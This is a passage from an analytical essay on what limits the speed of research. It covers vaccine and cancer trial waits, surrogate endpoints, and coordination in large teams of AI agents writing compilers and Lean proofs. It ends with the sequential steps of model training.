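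Nine months of pregnancy and two years of growth are a more plausible bottleneck when the goal is a cow that gives milk. But like the month-long improvements to the robot factory, they delay only the first benefit, as long as breeders can choose the next parents without waiting for the cow to be born and grow up.

Waiting is hardest to avoid when no existing record contains the information breeders need. They can predict how long a calf will stay healthy because earlier cows with similar genes have already lived out their lives. If they introduced a gene variant that no cow had ever carried, they would have to milk cows with that variant for five years to learn its effect over that time, unless early signs predicted the result.

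## Vaccine and drug trials: waiting that more participants cannot remove

Nobody has records of what a new vaccine does, so researchers have to test it and wait. They give the vaccine to one group of volunteers and a placebo (a dummy injection) to another, then compare how many people in each group fall ill. More volunteers bring the answer sooner, but only up to a point. We can estimate where that point was for the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020.

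### From a genetic sequence to a vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine took 11 months to develop, test and get through the FDA.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Chinese scientists release the virus's genetic sequence, and development begins | 0 |
| April | First volunteers receive a candidate vaccine | about 100 |
| 27 July | Main trial starts | 199 |
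| 14 November | Trial reaches 170 cases of COVID-19 | 309 |
| 20 November | Companies apply for emergency authorisation | 315 |
| 11 December | FDA authorises the vaccine | 336 |

In the main trial, 43,448 people received injections, with the two doses 21 days apart. Among people with no sign of earlier infection, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill a week or more after the second dose. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95% of cases.

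The companies saved time by overlapping steps that developers usually take in sequence. A briefing document from the FDA (2020) describes a single study that covered all three phases of testing, with the 360 phase 2 volunteers also counting towards phase 3. Manufacturing started before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Two days before applying for authorisation, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) expected to make up to 50 million doses by the end of the year, all of which would have been worthless if the FDA had refused. Overlapping steps mainly takes money, so a shortage of inputs had caused the delays that it removed.

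Other steps had to happen in order. The main trial couldn't start until phase 1 had identified a candidate and a safe dose, and researchers could measure the protection a second dose provided only after giving it.

Designing the vaccine took very little of the 11 months. Moderna, which developed a similar vaccine, settled on its design by 13 January, three days after the sequence came out. Designing it instantly would have saved Moderna only those three days. Both vaccines use messenger RNA, a technology that lets developers start work from a genetic sequence alone. The table does not include the decades researchers had spent developing that technology.

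### When extra volunteers stop helping

A vaccine trial usually ends after a set number of illnesses, not a set number of days. Pfizer and BioNTech planned their final analysis for 164 cases. Suppose 20,000 people receive the placebo and 0.012% of them fall ill each day. That makes 2.4 cases a day, so 164 cases take about 68 days. With 40,000 people on placebo, they take 34. (This ignores the few cases among vaccinated people.)

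The FDA also wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to reach two months. With the 21 days between doses, that takes about 81 days, however many people take part.

The two waits run at the same time, so the longer one determines when the company can apply. Cases count only from day 28, a week after the second dose. If everyone joins on the same day, the illustration gives:

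| People on placebo | Day of the 164th case | Day the follow-up rule is met | Earliest application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 165 | 81 | day 165 |
| 20,000 | 96 | 81 | day 96 |
| 40,000 | 62 | 81 | day 81 |
| 200,000 | 35 | 81 | day 81 |

Once a trial has about 26,000 people on placebo, adding volunteers saves no time. Similarly, in the strict formula for the robot factory, E = min(R, P), increasing the larger of R and P does not increase E.

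In the real trial, people joined over several months and the epidemic sped up. The first results, which BioNTech (2020) announced on 9 November, covered 94 cases that had taken 100 days to appear. Another 76 appeared in the next ten days. By then the trial had only just met the follow-up rule. According to the FDA, 50.6% of vaccinated people who had enrolled by 9 October had reached two months of follow-up.

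Late recruits made the two-month median follow-up rule harder to meet. The companies first enrolled about 30,000 people and later added about 14,000 more. Across both groups, only 43.9% of vaccinated people had reached two months, so the median fell short. The FDA accepted the application because the earlier group met the rule by itself.

### Events, biology and rules

A vaccine trial that is waiting for enough people to fall ill is short of inputs. Researchers can shorten the wait by enrolling more volunteers or by running the trial where infection is common.

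A trial also needs fewer cases to show that a vaccine works when the vaccine is more effective. Pfizer (2020) explained that the companies originally planned a first analysis at 32 cases but dropped it after talking to the FDA. If a vaccine prevents 95% of illness, about 30 of those 32 cases would be in the placebo group. A vaccine with no effect would produce a result at least that favorable by chance in about one of every eight million trials.

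Researchers can avoid waiting for natural infections by running a human challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers. In the first such study of COVID-19, led by Imperial College London, researchers put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy young adults, and 18 of the 34 they analysed became infected. At that rate, about 16 of 30 unvaccinated volunteers would become infected within a couple of weeks. If a vaccine prevented 95% of infections, only about one of 30 vaccinated volunteers would.

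That study started only in March 2021, three months after the FDA authorised the vaccine, partly because researchers first had to prepare a suitable virus and get ethical approval. A trial of sixty healthy young people also can't show whether a vaccine protects the elderly or has rare side effects. Challenge trials could still save a lot of time in a future epidemic, especially if researchers did much of the preparatory work in advance.

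Trials also have to wait for the immune system to respond, and adding volunteers does not shorten this wait. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, the vaccinated group began to have fewer cases than the placebo group about 12 days after the first dose. The 21 days between doses, however, were partly a choice, since some vaccines need only one dose.

The two-month rule was also a choice. Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), defended it in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, arguing that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. The FDA usually requires at least six months of safety data for a full licence, and the World Health Organization asked in a draft for three months of efficacy data before emergency use. Opposition from the administration delayed the two-month rule for several weeks, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs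 Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020).

A one-month rule would have cut the minimum in the illustration from 81 days to 51. But side effects wouldn't have appeared any earlier, so the FDA would have known less when it made its decision. Officials can change a rule, and more volunteers can speed up the count of cases, so only the biological waits could be a hard cap.

The same distinction applies to safety. Finding a rare side effect mostly requires more people. With about 19,000 vaccinated volunteers, the trial had a better than 83% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. To have the same chance with a side effect that affects one in 100,000, it would have needed about 180,000. Finding a late side effect requires time, because watching even a million volunteers for two months can't reveal a problem that starts in the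 third year.

Adding participants also cannot shorten the wait to learn how long protection lasts. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) reports that there were no data from beyond two months when regulators first authorised the vaccine. Over the longer follow-up, protection remained high but gradually declined.

### Why companies avoid long trials

Cancer researchers often have to wait for deaths among trial patients, because the FDA has usually wanted evidence that a drug helps patients live longer. This takes longest to show in patients who are likely to survive for years anyway.

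*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in total. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in total. A company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

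The patent system makes long trials especially unattractive to companies. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin. Without the extensions that some drugs receive, a three-year trial leaves at most 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial leaves at most two.

Budish and colleagues tested whether this affects what companies study by matching cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. They found nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. They found just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long, and fewer than 500 that aimed to prevent cancer.

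According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher receive 8.7% less research investment, after a rough adjustment for the years of life lost to each cancer. The drop is steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones.

Early cancers might get less research because they offer fewer promising ideas. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. Trials of these cancers can be short even when patients live long, and those with higher survival did not receive less research.

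The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs* (2015) describes a similar pattern in survival. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both more and less deadly blood cancers, but among other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits.

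That figure is quite uncertain because it assumes that research on other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as research on blood cancers did. Blood cancers are also easier to sample repeatedly, which may have helped researchers in other ways. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* also points out that the registry behind the data covers trials co-sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, which are not a random sample of all cancer trials. This could easily distort the comparison between public and private research.

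If the finding is right, a long wait can itself cause a shortage of research inputs. A subsidy for cancer prevention would pay for more trials, but each one would still take many years. A reliable early measurement would shorten the trials and make companies more willing to pay for them.

### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers might measure whether tumours shrink within a few months instead of waiting nine years to see who is still alive. This resembles the DNA test for bulls because researchers use records from past patients to predict how new ones will do.

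The FDA recently accepted another surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. According to AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, companies can now seek accelerated approval with evidence on minimal residual disease, the traces of cancer that remain after treatment.

To rely on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage, researchers need to know whether a drug that shrinks more tumours also makes the whole group of patients live longer. The JAMA guide *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* repeats the warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Patients whose tumours shrink do live longer than other patients, but they may have been healthier to begin with.

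Suppose 30 in 100 patients die of their cancer within two years. A new drug shrinks most tumours and cuts these deaths to 20, but its side effects kill another 12 patients. Tumour shrinkage, the surrogate, looks excellent, but total deaths rise from 30 to 32. Cancer Today lists toxic side effects as a possible reason early endpoints sometimes don't match survival. A 2023 workshop co-hosted by the FDA recommended that late-stage trials collect survival data on every patient, even when they use an earlier measure.

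The best-known failure involved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors used to give them to heart attack survivors because irregular beats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

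Validating a surrogate can take as long as waiting for the outcome itself. Researchers validated surrogates for heart disease through the Framingham Heart Study, which ran for decades, according to The ASCO Post. Later trials could use those surrogates without repeating the work. But a drug that works in a new way may break the link between the surrogate and the outcome, so existing surrogates are least reliable for such drugs.

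Researchers may also stop checking the final outcome. Only 12% of randomised blood cancer trials used overall survival as their main outcome, compared with 35% of solid tumour trials, according to *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers*.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's forecast for biology depends heavily on how long these waits are. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. He accepts that cells and animals grow at their own pace, and that some experiments can't start until others finish. That is part of why he expects progress to become about ten times as fast, rather than a hundred.

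Amodei has two main reasons for expecting even that much. The first is that a few broad tools, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, account for much of the progress in biology, and a much larger number of talented researchers could probably invent such tools far more often. The second is that clinical trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work.

Standard statistics support the point about weak drugs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect on the death rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many deaths:

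| Reduction in the death rate | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 50% | 65 |

To finish a trial in the same time, a company whose drug cuts the death rate by 10% would need about 34 times as many patients as a company whose drug halves it. A better drug can therefore shorten a trial more than any realistic increase in enrolment.

But a stronger effect shortens only the wait for events. Amodei suggests that the COVID-19 vaccines could arguably have been approved in about two months. The two doses and the week after them take 28 days, so that schedule would have required something like a challenge trial ready to start, and a regulator willing to decide before most delayed side effects could have appeared.

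Amodei thinks a drug could get through development and trials in about a year, with many drugs going through at once. Ten rounds of trial and error would then fit into a decade. If each round took three years, only three would fit, and testing more drugs in each round would not fully make up for the lost chances to learn from earlier results.

The sceptical calculations in *The Novelty Bottleneck* and by Duraisamy both depend on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, which is unknown. Scannell's criticism of poor biological models is also relevant, because AI can't supply much stronger drugs if it picks the wrong targets.

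There is little sign so far that AI has shortened the trials themselves. The larger trial of rentosertib, for example, will take about three years to produce its main results. Zasocitinib's trials were much quicker because psoriasis responds quickly to treatment, and trials of a psoriasis drug found without computers would also have been quick. If AI produces stronger drugs, the benefits will probably appear first in diseases like psoriasis.

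### Ageing and long-term safety

Long human lifespans don't by themselves mean that testing a drug against ageing must take decades. Suppose that 2% of the people in a trial would normally die each year, and that the drug immediately cuts this by 20%. With 10,000 people in each group, there would be about 360 deaths a year, so the 630 deaths needed to detect the effect would take 21 months. With 100,000 in each group, they would take about two months.

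A trial must last at least as long as the delay between taking the drug and seeing its effect. If people have to start at 50 to benefit at 70, the trial takes 20 years, however many volunteers there are. Detecting a harm that appears only after 20 years takes just as long, even if the benefit is immediate.

A surrogate could shorten this wait too, and Amodei suggests that reliable biological markers of ageing would allow much faster trials. Researchers already have blood tests that estimate how quickly someone is ageing. To validate one as a surrogate, they would need to show that drugs which improve the test result also lengthen healthy life, but nobody has yet proved that any drug slows ageing in people. The first such drug would still need a long trial, unless regulators accepted evidence from mice and other short-lived animals.

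The long-term safety of a new kind of drug is therefore a more convincing example of a hard cap than the time between cattle generations. Researchers can test a thousand such drugs at once, but they must still wait thirty years to directly observe any drug's thirty-year effects. They also have no earlier patients from whom to learn which early signs predict those effects.

But doctors don't have to wait that long to start using the drug. The FDA authorised the COVID-19 vaccine after two months of follow-up, while the companies planned to keep watching participants for two years. If regulators treated a drug against ageing the same way, patients could benefit decades sooner, but millions might have taken it before anyone discovered a harm that appears late.

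## Teams of AI agents: what lets more of them help

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running programs, editing files and reacting to the results. With enough computing power, a company can add a hundred agents to a project in minutes, whereas hiring and training a hundred programmers takes months. Software projects also involve much less waiting than vaccine trials. This makes agent teams one of the best places to look for a limit on how much extra researchers can help, because research inputs can grow enormously while the tools stay the same.

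### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 AI agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. All 16 agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, where Carlini works. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

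No agent was in charge of the others. Each had its own copy of the program and usually picked the most obvious problem next. It claimed the problem by saving a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control software forced the second to pick another.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile, such as the database SQLite.

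Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Having 16 agents didn't help, because they could see only one problem to work on.

Carlini used GCC, a well-established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent had a different selection, so they could fix different bugs at the same time.

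Suppose, for illustration, that 40 bugs remain, each in a different file, and an agent can fix one bug per round. Without GCC, the first bug hides the rest, so a team of any size fixes only one bug per round. With GCC, each agent reaches one of the 40 bugs at random, so 16 agents fix about 13 different bugs in the first round. The advantage shrinks as fewer bugs remain, since a team can fix at most four bugs when only four are left.

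GCC therefore let more of the agents help, while the team stayed the same size. Unlike many of the earlier cases, this one includes direct evidence that extra workers had stopped helping before the new tool arrived. But Carlini didn't time the same work with fewer agents, so the size of the gain is unknown. The method also worked only because someone had already written a good C compiler. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have nothing to compare it with. Even after every file worked separately, some pairs of files still failed together, so the agents had to search for those pairs too.

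More agents or a better division of the work seemed unlikely to fix some other problems. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, the compiler needed to produce a piece of code smaller than 32 kilobytes, but its version was over 60, so it used GCC for that part. New features also often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile a large real program. This resembles the case of the trillion copies of GPT-3, in which the workers lack a skill and only a better model helps.

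### Proofs that agents can write in pieces

Mathematicians can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and a computer checks every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

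Several agents can work on a proof at the same time, even though each step rests on earlier ones. Suppose a theorem follows from lemma B, and lemma B follows from lemma A. One agent can prove the theorem by assuming B, because it needs B's exact statement but not its proof. A second can prove B by assuming A, while a third proves A. The proof checker Lean checks each piece, so no agent has to read or trust another's work.

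Choosing which lemmas to prove is harder to divide among agents than proving them. If a lemma turns out to be false, any agent that assumed it has wasted its work, and someone has to find a replacement before the proof can be finished. A team that starts with a good plan can therefore prove a long chain of lemmas in far fewer sequential steps than a team that has to discover the plan along the way.

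Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. Agents used the map to decide what to prove next. The platform also made up for the agents' poor memory over long tasks. This would probably have helped a single agent too, so coordination doesn't fully explain the success.

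*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents can't simply share a set of files and fill in the gaps. The agents' edits interfere with each other, and when one file changes, Lean has to recheck everything that depends on it. Large projects therefore pass all changes through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

The Fermat agents proved one theorem every 32 seconds on average. If each theorem had needed two minutes in a single queue, the queue would have taken 41 days, however many agents there were. Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof and never changes the statement, so a new proof can't break anything that relies on that statement. This lets computers check many proofs at once. For the same reason, people need to check only that the main statements mean what they should, while agents add thousands of smaller ones.

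A month later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The agents started from a plan prepared in advance. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show an initial blueprint drawn from 139 papers and books, while the finished project lists 715. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. That many tasks can keep dozens of agents busy, but most of a team of a thousand would have been idle until someone split the tasks further.

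The plan also contained mistakes. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair, and the most serious one led to a new theorem. Still, both projects had a large advantage over most research because mathematicians had already found the proofs. Andrew Wiles needed about a year to repair a gap that a reviewer exposed in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993.

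Neither project varied the size of its team, so they show that dozens of agents can work at once but not how much time each extra agent saves. One relevant measurement comes from FormaTheoria, an earlier project led from Tsinghua University that proved four theorems on the way to the same classification. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that this made the work 4.2 times as fast as running everything in sequence.

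The project's network of proofs contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements is 458 statements long. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depends on, unlimited agents could finish about 66 times as fast as one agent. The measured gain was far smaller, so the length of the chain probably wasn't the main limit. Having too few agents, uneven tasks and making changes one at a time could all have reduced the gain.

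### From dozens of agents to a thousand

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem again, this time without Prove2Me.

| | First proof | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote, in tokens (word fragments) | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
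| Direction from a researcher | occasional | none |
| Lemmas supplied from the first proof | none | 47 |

The repeat was about nine times as fast, but not all of that speedup can be due to the larger team. The repeat needed a third as many tokens, probably because it used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas. It also wrote about three times as many tokens an hour, which a larger team could more easily explain.

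Yet the repeat used at least ten times as many agents, so the average agent wrote less than a third as much per hour. Crowding may be the cause, or the new agents may have spent more of their time reading or waiting for Lean. Only a repeat with the same model, the same lemmas and fewer agents could show which.

In smaller tests, about 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin's team gave each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine and set up a shared database where agents could claim tasks and leave notes. The virtual machines supplied more research inputs, and the database helped the agents divide the work.

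### Experiments on working together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is one of the few studies to compare ways of organising agents on the same work. It found that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, with clear instructions and a clear result, but have trouble working as equals.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million (冷眸, 2026, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*).

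The comparison overstates the benefit of coordination, because about half of the 266 flaws were in parts of the code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

The overlap between the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the coordinated agents missed. They found about 133 flaws in the shared area, including 12 of the independent agents' 21. If those 21 were typical, the coordinated agents found 57% of the flaws there and missed about 100. Both groups were more likely to find the easy flaws, so the true number missed was probably higher, and more agents would have had plenty left to find.

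The agents had more trouble with work in which one change affects another. In a second experiment, teams of up to about 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based computer game. Anthropic varied the number of agents, the model and how the team was organised. Some teams chose their own groups, some had fixed roles, and some had a chief executive agent. These arrangements made little difference, and adding agents didn't automatically make a team more efficient.

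The choice of model mattered more. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often edited the same files and still completed many changes. Dividing the files lets more agents work at once, but it doesn't help with a change that requires editing many files.

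Combining information can be hard even for a small team. In a third experiment, each of four agents knew some facts that the others didn't, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong answer, so they had to pool what they knew before voting. Teams using three of the older models chose correctly only 17–18% of the time, and teams using Mythos 5 about 85%. The better model made teams much more accurate, but they still did worse on this task than a single agent with all the facts, which was right almost every time.

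### Copies of one model

New agents avoid one cause of Brooks's law, the need to train new staff. Trammell points out that they can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share their code and records immediately. Replacing human researchers with agents could therefore raise the ceiling a lot in one step.

But copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, more than half built one of just two kinds of program. In another test, agents competing for places in a queue all wrote programs that applied 30 times a second. In one run, these programs made 2.4 million requests, of which 117 were accepted.

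Statistics gives a simple ceiling for one kind of teamwork. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity, such as how much a change would speed up a program, and the team takes the average. Let c be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent agents:

N/(1 + (N − 1)·c) = 1/(c + (1 − c)/N)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the correlation in place of the serial share. At c = 0.1, a hundred agents are worth 9.2 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than ten. Halving the correlation, perhaps by mixing several models, would raise the limit to twenty. The formula applies only to averaging, though. Similarity also hurts a team that needs just one good idea, but the size of the loss depends on how many different ideas its members try.

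Larger groups can also be more uniform. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which random pairs of agents were rewarded for choosing the same word. Larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word, sometimes one that the agents had individually disfavoured. The outcome became nearly certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Because these experiments rewarded agreement, they may exaggerate how uniform groups would be in research, where agents can benefit from disagreeing.

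Trammell considers the lack of variety among current AI agents a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". But companies can retrain models far more easily than anyone can change a human brain, so Trammell expects agent teams to eventually become more diverse than human teams.

### Putting the work together

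*Multi-Agents* (Walden Yan, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, organises its own teams of agents. Agents that write code in parallel often make conflicting small choices about style and unusual cases. Cognition has found it useful to let several agents contribute ideas but only one write at a time. This keeps the code consistent, but extra agents can speed up only the thinking around the writing.

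Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Problems with combining work may also explain this gap, because someone has to review new code, test it and fit it together with everything else before a company can release it.

Under Amdahl's law, if AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30% provided that coding had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. To raise them further, companies would need to review and combine changes faster.

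But the study can't show that integration caused the gap. Companies may be putting more changes into each release, or programmers may be making many small changes of little value. The 180% is also the top of a range, so it may not describe the same programmers as the 30%. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift. Lattner's lesson is that design and stewardship become more important once AI automates the writing of code.

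### The NanoGPT speedrun

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to AI research. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model has about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants may change almost any part of the training program, and everyone can read the code behind each record.

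Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record was on average only about 4.6% faster than the one before, but together they made training 31 times as fast. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, account for a speed-up of about 21 times, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Some of those deeper ideas have influenced work outside the contest. For example, the optimiser Muon, which adjusts a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the speedrun and later helped train much larger models.

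Four of the records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. All four changes were fairly simple, but so were many recent changes by people, and four examples are too few to compare agents with people.

The history of records is weak evidence about the value of extra researchers, because it leaves out failed attempts and the amount of work behind each success. Contributors also joined as the easy improvements were running out, so if progress per person fell, either crowding or harder ideas could be the cause.

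### Two tests for crowding and dependence

Trammell has proposed two ways to use the speedrun to measure these effects. One is to give larger and larger teams of agents the same amount of time and compare their progress. The other is to check whether past improvements would have worked separately or only in a certain order.

For the test with a fixed period, all teams should start from the same version of the program. Repeating it from a later version would then measure how much harder the ideas had become. The invented results below show how much faster each team makes the training program in one day:

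| Team | Starting from an early record | Starting from a later record, four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 8% | 4% |
| 100 agents | 16% | 8% |
| 1,000 agents | 18% | 9% |

The ideas are equally hard within each column, so comparing its entries shows the effect of crowding. Going from 10 agents to 100 doubles progress, which fits Jones's equation with λ = 0.3. That equation would predict 32% for 1,000 agents starting from the early record, so a result of only 18% would suggest a ceiling. Each row keeps the team the same and shows the effect of ideas getting harder. Progress halves once the program is four times as fast, which implies that β is one half.

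If a single team grew from 10 agents to 100 between the early record and the later one, both records would show 8%. An observer couldn't tell whether adding agents was useless or ideas had become harder to find.

Trammell also suggests repeating the test with better coordination tools. If a new tool raised the result for 1,000 agents from 18% to 30% and left the result for 10 agents at 8%, it would raise the ceiling. If it helped every team by the same proportion, it would only make research more productive, like a higher δ in Jones's equation.

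A test of larger agent teams would have to add processors along with agents. Otherwise the largest teams might be waiting for a machine, and the test would reveal a shortage of equipment. SkyPilot's experiment, in which one agent worked nine times as fast with 16 processors, varied only the equipment. As of April 2026, nobody had published a test of large agent teams on the speedrun.

A model's training data could also distort the results, because the winning programs are public. Agents that start from an old record may remember the improvements that followed. They would then progress quickly from that record and much more slowly from the latest one, even if new ideas were equally hard to find from both. They might also all try the same remembered idea, which would make crowding look worse than it is.

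Researchers could test whether improvements depend on each other by adding them to the original program one at a time and then in pairs. If two changes each make training 10% faster alone, and together make it 21% faster, they are separable, and two teams could have found them at the same time. If one does nothing until the other is in place, people would probably have had to find them in order. Testing all 2,926 pairs of 77 changes once, at up to 45 minutes per run, would take about three months on one machine, or about a day on a hundred.

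Some changes only adjust an earlier one, so nobody can test them separately. Two changes that work independently may still have had to be discovered in a particular order, if the success of one gave someone the idea for the other. The test is therefore better at finding improvements that depended on earlier ones than at proving that the rest could all have been discovered at the same time.

Experiments on the speedrun are also unusually quick. Each run takes 1.43 minutes, so a team can do about a thousand in a row in a day, each using the result of the last. Researchers could learn a lot from the results about how well agents coordinate, but much less about research in which a single training run takes weeks.

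## Training runs: steps that must follow one another

Leading AI models take weeks or months to train, and much of that work has to happen in sequence.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, chips run a batch of text through the model, work out how to change every weight so that the model predicts the text slightly better, and update the weights. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous one has finished. If a company computed a million updates at once from the starting weights, it would only have a million estimates of the first update.

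Suppose a run needs a million updates and each takes five seconds. The run then lasts five million seconds, or 58 days.

Real runs are similar in length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, so it needed roughly 350,000 updates or more. *Dion3* (2026) estimates about 16 seconds per update for Kimi K2, another large Chinese model. At that pace, 350,000 updates would take 65 days. A small model can need nearly as many updates, but each is much faster. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights completed 254,313 updates in 40 hours, at 0.56 seconds each.

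### What more chips can do

Extra chips can process more text in each update. This gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, so each update can safely be larger and training needs fewer of them. But once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. Even a perfect estimate is only reliable near the current weights, so training still has to make one update after another.

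The critical batch size is roughly where these returns start to diminish. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines it as the largest batch for which doubling the batch still almost halves the number of updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018:

progress per update = maximum progress/(1 + critical batch size/batch size)

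This formula has the same form as the one for E in the robot factory, with the batch size in place of R and the critical batch size in place of P. At the critical batch size, each update achieves half the maximum. If the run above uses that batch size, switching to even an infinitely large batch can only cut the number of updates from a million to 500,000.

Extra chips can also shorten each update, because the same calculation can be split among them. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) simulated this for a model with 70 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 chips. Using eight times as many chips cut the time per update from 2.1 seconds to 0.56, making it 3.75 times as fast. Splitting the model further brought no more speed, because of the extra communication between chips.

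Suppose both effects apply to the 58-day run, and the company first shortens the updates and then enlarges the batch:

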